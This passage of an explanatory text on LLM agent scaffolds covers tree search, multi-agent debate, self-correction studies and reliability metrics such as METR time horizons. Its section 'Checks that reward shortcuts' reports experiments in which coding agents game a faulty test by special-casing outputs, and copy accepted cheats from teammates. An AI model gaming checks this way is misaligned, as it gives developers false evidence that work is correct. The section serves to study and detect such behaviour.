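A plain loop follows one line of reasoning, so a bad first step can ruin the attempt. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a program explore several lines and drop the least promising. Their best-known test is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can take 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6, then multiply 4 by 6. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24.

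The search has three rounds, one for each equation:

1. GPT-4 proposes several possible next equations for each set of remaining numbers.
2. It rates each result three times as sure, maybe or impossible to reach 24.
3. The program keeps the five results with the best ratings.

These are the results on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Games solved | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% | About $0.005 |
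| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% | About $0.47 |
| Any correct answer among 100 chains | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree search, keeping one result per round | 45% | Not reported |
| Tree search, keeping five results per round | 74% | $0.74 |

The headline comparison is 74% against 4%, but the search cost about 150 times as much as a single chain. The fairest comparison is with the 49%. A program can easily check whether an equation makes 24, so a user really could sample 100 chains and keep a correct one. The search solved 25 more games than that for 57% more money. (The published token counts don't add up to $0.74 at GPT-4's prices at the time. They would if the search used 14,000 prompt tokens per game instead of the listed 1,400.)

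Most of the benefit came from dropping bad starts. About 60% of the single chains had failed after their first equation. The quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the ratings. With GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 rating, the search solved 64% of games, but with the roles reversed it solved only 31%. In small crosswords, allowing the search to backtrack raised the share of correct words from 20% to 60%. The ratings sometimes hurt the crossword search, because GPT-4 rejected correct words that were obsolete.

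The gain from tree search depends on how much a wrong start hurts the final answer. On 100 GSM8K problems, a simpler version of the search raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90%, and on StrategyQA from 82% to 83%. A short program can solve the Game of 24 by trying all 7,680 combinations of order, operators and brackets, which takes almost no compute and never misses a solution. Tree search makes more sense when a model can judge partial solutions but no program can generate them.

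### One agent or several

A scaffold can also divide a task among several agents, each a model with its own context. Some systems have an orchestrator that assigns work and collects the results, and others let the agents exchange messages directly. Using more agents usually means more model calls, so a gain over one agent with one attempt may come from the extra compute.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies for this problem. Multi-agent systems beat a single greedy answer in 123 comparisons that also had a sampled baseline, such as a majority vote. In 53 of these, the gain disappeared or became a loss against the sampled baseline. When the baseline used sampling or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

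In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, whether debate appeared to help depended on the baseline. Five agents answered each question, then debated. A single agent averaged 67.0%, and the debate raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote over the five answers given before the debate scored 74.7%, so the debate took more computation than the vote and was less accurate.

Such a loss is possible whenever agents talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose each round of debate corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones. Accuracy then moves towards

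0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 67%,

so debate helps agents that start below 67% and hurts those that start above it. This assumes that the two rates stay the same however many agents are right.

The cost of a debate also rises quickly, because each agent reads the others' answers. If *K* agents answer in each of *T* rounds and read the previous round's messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

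independent samples, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With five agents, two rounds and prompts as long as the answers (*r* = 0.5), that comes to 20 samples. A fair baseline for this debate would therefore be a vote over 20 answers, not five.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent system, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. It tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent did best, or was statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and a multi-agent debate averaged 38.0%. The Gemini results need some caution because Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting didn't reliably control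 how much the model reasoned.

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from it, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context they came from. However, the argument assumes that one agent makes perfect use of its context. A model that loses track of a long or cluttered context may do better when several agents each read a part of it, and the inequality doesn't rule out gains from extra computation.

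These studies mostly concern questions without tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent structure on tasks that require actions, with the same tools and the same limit on total iterations. Average success rates on four of the six benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | One agent | Several with an orchestrator | Several exchanging messages |
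|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench, office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial research divides well among agents because they can read regulatory filings and news at the same time, but crafting does not divide well. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. When an orchestrator split the task among three agents, it gave one the recipe search, another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third the crafting. The messages between them used up the budget.

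Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule is loose, since letting agents exchange messages still helped slightly on Workbench, where a single agent exceeds that rate, and extra agents helped little on web research, where it doesn't. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, though it predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. How well a task splits into independent parts seems a better first guide than the number of agents, and developers can check this by listing which parts could run without waiting for another's result.

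### How far the scaffold moves a score

The interface, like the number of agents, can change a score. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore attributes a result to the model, its scaffold and its environment together. Its example is SWE-agent, an early coding system whose commands for finding, editing and testing files changed what a model could do without changing its parameters.

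The effect is still large in late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small interactive environments whose rules it has to work out by acting. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. His "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Fable therefore leads by about 9 points on the standard setup, but Astra leads by 21 if each model's highest score counts.

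Both comparisons can be useful. The standard setup shows how models perform with a scaffold that wasn't tuned for them, and the adapted one shows what a developer can achieve with some work. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard score mixes the two. The scaffold also doesn't account for most of the progress on this test, since the ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026) reported scores under 1% for the leading models at launch.

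### Choosing tools, memory, context and a stopping rule

Each part of a scaffold involves a trade-off, and a poor choice usually leaves signs in the trajectory.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How failure shows in a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| A few narrow tools | Calls are easy to check, restrict and log | The model repeats invalid calls or works around a missing command |
| General tools, such as a command line | They cover tasks that nobody planned for | Actions change things that the task didn't involve |
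| Keeping the full record as memory | No result gets lost | An early mistake reappears later as an established fact |
| Rewriting a summary after each step | The prompt stays short and can leave out unchecked reasoning | The model looks up a result again because the summary omitted it |
| A long context | Early evidence stays available | The model follows old or irrelevant material |
| A short context | Each call costs less and has fewer distractions | The model reopens files it has already read |
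| Letting the model decide when to stop | It needs no extra calls | The final answer has no observation to support it |
| An outside check before stopping | It catches unsupported answers | The check keeps rejecting a finished answer |
| A limit on steps | It caps the cost of a stuck run | The run ends in the middle of useful work |

Developers should read trajectories before adding tools, because a bad result may come from the tool or from the way the model uses it. In ReAct's HotpotQA failures, an empty search result suggests a fault in the search tool, while three identical searches in a row suggest a fault in the model. A scaffold can detect exact repeats and prompt the model for a different action. Verma and colleagues found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took right after a thought were invalid, so a plausible thought doesn't guarantee that the next command will run.

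The quality of a summary depends on the model that writes it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 managed the context for Qwen3 on SWE-bench, a judge model rated only 37% of the runs as preserving the evidence well, and the summary alone lowered the success rate by 3.5 points. When Claude Opus 4.5 both managed the context and worked on the tasks, 97% of the runs were rated as preserving the evidence well.

The effect of the summary depends on how much context the main model keeps. Vohra and colleagues kept the first five steps and the most recent ones and dropped the middle. Extending this window from 25 to 50 steps moved the Opus result on SWE-bench from 2.4 points below plain ReAct to 0.3 below. Differences this small could be partly chance, but the direction makes sense, because a better summary can't restore details that the main model needs and no longer has. A reasonable way to choose the window's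 size is to compare it with the length of a typical successful run.

The choice of stopping rule depends first on whether anything outside the model can confirm success. On SWE-bench, the model can run tests. On GAIA, it has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and the context manager accepted poorly supported answers more often. Strict checking can also lower scores, because lucky guesses count as correct on a benchmark. Vohra and colleagues found that plain ReAct solved 15.6% of the GAIA attempts where the Opus system had an answer rejected and then failed, but evidence in the trajectory supported only a fifth of those correct answers.

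Developers can set a step limit by checking how many steps successful runs take. In Yao and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, fewer than 1% of the trajectories with correct answers used all seven steps, so a higher limit would have improved results by almost nothing. Modern coding tasks can take far more steps, but the same check works. If successful runs rarely come near the limit, runs that reach it are probably stuck. If many successful runs finish just below it, the limit is probably too low.

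## Having the model check and revise its own work

In an agentic loop, a failed test or an error message can show a model that its work is wrong. Many tasks offer no such signal, so developers often ask the model to review and improve its answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model relies only on its own judgement. Revision with outside feedback differs because a test, a tool or the correct answer supplies information the model lacked when it first answered.

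### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model as writer, critic and editor:

1. The model writes a first draft.
2. A second prompt asks the same model for feedback that names a specific fault and a way to fix it.
3. The model rewrites the draft, with all earlier drafts and feedback still in its prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to four times, or until the feedback calls for no more changes.

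In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop. The feedback notes that this is slow and suggests the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which the next draft uses. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Text that uses 20 to 30 given words | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
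| GSM8K | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Judges of the conversation task chose between the draft and the revision, so the two scores add up to 100 and measure preference. The 49-point difference therefore isn't comparable with a gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, which is scored on accuracy, revision added almost nothing. ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although a quarter of its answers were wrong. Self-Refine used no outside information in these tests. When Madaan and colleagues let an outside source flag the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5%.

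*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model start a task again after a failure. An evaluator judges each attempt, which often uses a ReAct loop. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The scaffold keeps up to three notes and adds them to the prompt for the next attempt.

The evaluator is where outside information enters, and it differed between tasks. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems.

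| Task | How the evaluator judged an attempt | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | Compared the answer with the correct one | 39% | 51% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-3 | Used the game's completion signal and a rule that caught repeated actions and long runs | About 75% | 97% |
| HumanEval in Python, GPT-4 | Ran up to six tests that the model had written | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP in Python, GPT-4 | Ran up to six tests that the model had written | 80% | 77% |

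The ALFWorld figures count a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so they are closer to pass@12 than to the single-run scores that Yao and colleagues reported for ReAct. The programming results depended on the quality of the tests the model wrote. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval, and the loop never revised them because it stopped as soon as a program passed.

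On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with Reflexion. When it reflected without running tests, it solved 52%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern fits the GSM8K result from Self-Refine, where the model was also better at using evidence of an error than at finding the error itself.

### Taking the correct answer away

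In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much earlier gains from self-correction depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop. They first followed the earlier method, in which a program compares each of the model's answers with the correct one and stops the revision when they match. Then they removed the comparison, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The scores are for up to two rounds of revision.

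| Model and benchmark | First answer | Correct answer ends revision | No outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the correct answer is used to decide when to stop revising, revision can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and even random guessing can raise the score as self-correction would. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 75.8% of them right before revising. A program that kept those right answers and made two different guesses among the other four options on the rest would score 75.8 + 24.2 × 2/4 = 87.9%, almost as much as GPT-3.5 scored by revising.

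The wording of the request contributed to the losses. GPT-3.5 was told to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. With more neutral prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost only 0.5 to 3.5 points on 200 GSM8K questions, which could be chance. But Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% even though its prompt explicitly allowed for the answer being correct. The results show no benefit for any of these models and clear harm for some.

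Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt had inflated one of the Self-Refine results. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model check for missing ones. With these prompts, ChatGPT used 44% of the words in its first drafts and 67% after revision. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the words at the start, a version of the same model used 81.8% in its first drafts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

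Revision also has to beat other uses of the same compute. One round of critique and revision takes three model calls, which could instead produce three answers for a majority vote. On GSM8K, such a vote raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no major study in which prompting alone produced reliable self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. They consider a comparison fair if the first answer had the same resources as the revision. If a method searches the web only while revising, for example, any improvement may come from the search rather than the revision. They identify feedback as the bottleneck, because models revise well when the feedback is reliable. Some tasks make reliable feedback easy, such as listing politicians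 born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Training on large sets of corrections also worked.

### Weighing repairs against damage

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then revises its answers. If revision corrects 20% of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 5% of the 80 right ones, the model gains 4 right answers and loses 4, so its accuracy stays at 80% despite the extra calls.

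More generally, if the first answers have accuracy *a*, and revision repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, then

accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) breaks self-correction down in the same way, into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Revision helps only while *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *s*), the same balance that limits debate between agents. With the rates above, the break-even point is 80%:

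| First answers right | Repaired (points) | Spoiled (points) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.0 | 3.0 | 65.0% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 80.0% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 4.5 | 87.5% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 4.75 | 91.25% |

More rounds don't raise this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that when the two rates stay fixed, accuracy converges on the break-even point regardless of its starting value, so a model that starts at 95% would fall towards 80%.

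The rates vary with the model and the task. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models fixed a share of their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as a stronger model did, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to fix. A repair rate measured on an old model may therefore overestimate the rate for a stronger replacement.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) counts the wrong answers that more recent models repaired and the right answers they lost. Its tests include SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The middle columns below show these counts converted to shares of the wrong and right first answers, respectively.

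| Model and benchmark | First answer | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 73% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |

On SAT problems, a model can check an answer by putting its values into the formula, so it has little reason to abandon a right one. On BBEH, Haiku fixed the same share of wrong answers as the model in the worked example but changed far more right answers to wrong ones. It did this to 77% of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, probably because they were lucky guesses that a second guess replaced. Gemini spoils few right answers, so revision should help it as long as its initial accuracy is below about 88%,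 but it starts at 84% and has little to gain. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with the first answer, so their gains don't show that revising beats voting.

Revision seems to make answers worse mostly when the model finds a problem that isn't there. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports that when five models without reasoning enabled revised their answers to materials-science questions, they made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 70% of the cases where the answer got worse, the model had identified a nonexistent problem.

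Some gains from revision involve no new reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated changes in the answer from changes in whether a script could read it. If 15 of 100 first replies run out of tokens before the answer, and 12 of those questions get a readable right answer on the second try, accuracy rises by 12 points even if the model never found a mistake. In five small tests of two large models, revision raised scores by up to 27.5 points, but the net gain was exactly zero among questions where both answers were readable. In a larger set of tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, readability also accounted for most of the change in scores wherever many first answers were unreadable.

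A tester can measure both rates on a few hundred questions with known answers, counting unreadable replies separately. Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from revising only the answers a model is unsure about, because the smallest models were poor at judging their own answers and the larger ones changed too few answers for the restriction to make much difference.

### Training models to check themselves

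Researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to improve a model's second attempts at problems. According to *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the trained model corrected 14.5% of its errors on MATH, compared with 9.5% for the original. It mainly learned to keep its right answers, and the share it changed to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. After training, revising its answers raised its accuracy by 4.4 points.

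Reasoning models check their work inside a single chain of thought, and R1-Zero learned to do this without human examples. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its simplified setting, a model trained only on the shortest correct solutions never learns to backtrack, because those solutions contain no wrong turns. A model rewarded for correct answers and penalized for length does learn to backtrack, and a second model can learn this by imitating the first one's full chains.

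*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar gap in real training data. Ordinary instruction-training datasets contained almost no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while two large datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 per example. Tsui also planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. On average, 14 models without reasoning training corrected the error 64.5% less often when it was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this difference.

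These figures don't show that "Wait" makes a model reliable. Every reply in the experiment contained an error, so it couldn't test whether "Wait" also leads models to change right answers. The planted errors were also easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Prompting a model to check again doesn't help if it can't recognise its mistake even when the mistake is presented as someone else's.

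Reasoning models' checks seem to correct few final answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 reasoning chains from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. They marked each point where a chain reached a possible answer and counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

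This is partly because many first answers were already right. If 80% are right, a 3-point gain removes 15% of the errors, which may justify the extra tokens. The method also misses errors that a model catches before its first full answer, because it counts those checks as ordinary reasoning.

Reflection seems to help more as training data than when a model uses it while answering. Kang and colleagues trained two models on reasoning chains cut off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens in each training set. Models trained on the longest chains scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

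Reinforcement learning can also change where a model backtracks without changing how much. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that the average chain was about 7,140 tokens long both before and after such training, and that overall backtracking hardly changed. The trained model backtracked more on problems it could solve and less on those beyond its ability. Merely allowing a model to backtrack is less effective. In the puzzles of *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), an option to undo moves raised some weaker models' accuracy by 1.1% to 2.7% but lowered that of stronger models, which rarely used it, by 1.8% to 5.8%.

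### Confirmation bias within a chain

A chain of thought can also justify an answer the model already favoured. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) looked for this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's initial belief by the probability it gave each option before reasoning, then compared this with the chain it wrote.

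When Mistral-7B strongly favoured one option on a CommonsenseQA question, it wrote shorter chains of thought, with more support for that option and fewer reasons against the others. Its answer usually stayed the same, whether right or wrong. Writing out steps lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0% but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems, where a calculation can contradict a first impression.

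If strong beliefs crowd out relevant facts, supplying those facts should make written steps more useful. Wan and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA. With the facts supplied, the gain from written steps rose as predicted for Mistral (from 3.5 to 7.4 points) and Llama 3 (from 2.6 to 5.7), but fell for OLMo 2 (from 3.5 to 2.6). The link between belief and reasoning is also only a correlation, and keeping a confident answer is reasonable when it is right. Still, a model reviewing its own work may write a fluent defence of a mistake. Asking the question in a new conversation, without the earlier answer, gives a more independent check, though the model may repeat the error.

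### Checks that reward shortcuts

Outside feedback helps only if passing the check means the work is right. Suppose a task asks for a function that squares a number, but one test wrongly expects 10 for an input of 3. Correct code fails that test, while code with a special rule that returns 10 for 3 passes, and the loop records a success. Getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking.

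Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test of this kind and told them not to cheat on it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. Of the agents working alone, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

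A cheat in the record gives an agent both a working method and a sign that cheating is allowed, and the experiments suggest that both matter. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted that sentence. When a note in the record reported that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats then cheated too.

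Models responded very differently to seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. In another experiment, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem had a test that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

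Developers can detect a false gain with tests that the agent can't see or edit. If revision raises the pass rate from 60% to 75% on visible tests but only from 60% to 64% on equally difficult hidden ones, 11 of the 15 points probably come from fitting the visible tests. Vaid's results suggest deleting rejected cheats from a shared record instead of just labelling them, and correcting faulty tests quickly. Adding a note that the test was faulty roughly halved how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra copied the cheat, but GPT-5.6 Luna still copied it 81% of the time.

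## Measuring how reliable a loop is

A loop that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks, and it may fail a task that it completed on an earlier run. A single success rate doesn't show either problem, so measuring reliability requires testing the agent on tasks of different lengths and running each task several times.

### How errors accumulate

As in the Tower of Hanoi example, a loop that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, if its errors are independent and never repaired. At 99% per step, it completes all 100 steps of a 100-step task 37% of the time.

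Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can complete with success rate *s*:

number of steps = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a 50% success rate, this gives a task length of 69 steps when each step is right 99% of the time, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step would look trivial on a benchmark of short questions, but here it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

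The formula underestimates reliability when the loop can repair its errors. If error messages and tests let it fix nine of every ten mistakes, the uncorrected error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

An estimate based on the accuracy of early steps is too optimistic when errors become more frequent as the run goes on. If accuracy falls steadily from 99% at the first step to 97% at the hundredth, and the loop corrects no errors, only 13% of runs succeed.

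Sinha and colleagues looked for such a decline with a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn, the model is given a word and adds its number to a running total. The models answered without written reasoning. Most were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

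To find the cause, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose. Errors in the history also lowered the accuracy of larger models, but not of reasoning models. Written reasoning also let models do more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without it, while R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100 with it. Adding numbers is much simpler than most agentic work, where a wrong belief about a file or a customer can mislead even a model that ignores its earlier arithmetic errors.

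### Time horizons

Steps are hard to count in real work, because one command may do what another agent does in ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure is as follows:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of their successful attempts and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.
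2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people, and the human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it.

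Newer models' horizons have become too long for the existing tasks to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

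The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

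A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% one

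Few businesses would accept a tool that fails half the time, so users often want to know what a 50% horizon implies about horizons at higher success rates. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes estimating these by assuming a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent still on track has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Ord called the evidence for this model "merely suggestive".

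He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, *k*. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *h*,

success rate = 0.5ˣ, where *x* = (*t*/*h*)ᵏ.

With *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, and with *k* below 1 it declines. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. The choice matters a great deal for an agent with GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes:

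| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |

The measured 80% horizon of 25 minutes is much closer to the second column. The order of the two predictions reverses for very long tasks. At four times the 50% horizon, the constant hazard predicts 6% success and the declining hazard predicts 20%.

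Neither of the 99% horizons in the bottom row is very reliable. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A declining hazard curve also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of 8 hours, each with a constant hazard. In the first half hour, 27% of runs fail. After four hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and under 5% of them fail in the next half hour. The overall hazard falls even though each task's hazard stays constant. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve with one result per task, however precise, can't distinguish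 this effect from a falling hazard within tasks.

Repeated runs can test whether the hazard stays constant during a task. If it does for every task, succeeding four times in a row on a task is as likely as succeeding once on a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four straight successes should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this means that the hazard rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

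That reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. The assumption failed in all four of Zhao's experiments with two open-weight reasoning models. The models did worse on the same steps when those steps were the first half of a task twice as long. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect in METR's tasks is unknown. Someone who needs 95% reliability on 20-minute tasks should test models on tasks of that length, because their reliability can't be safely inferred from any published curve.

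### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a single task that an agent solves with probability *p*, and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

A task solved 80% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, and a pass^3 of 0.8³, or 51%. For a whole benchmark, the calculation has to be done for each task before averaging, because benchmarks with the same average can behave very differently:

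| Benchmark | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task solved 80% of the time | 80% | 99% | 51% |
| Half always solved, half solved 60% of the time | 80% | 97% | 61% |
| Four-fifths always solved, one-fifth never | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the first case, any task may fail on any attempt. In the last, retrying is useless, but the agent is perfectly predictable, so a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

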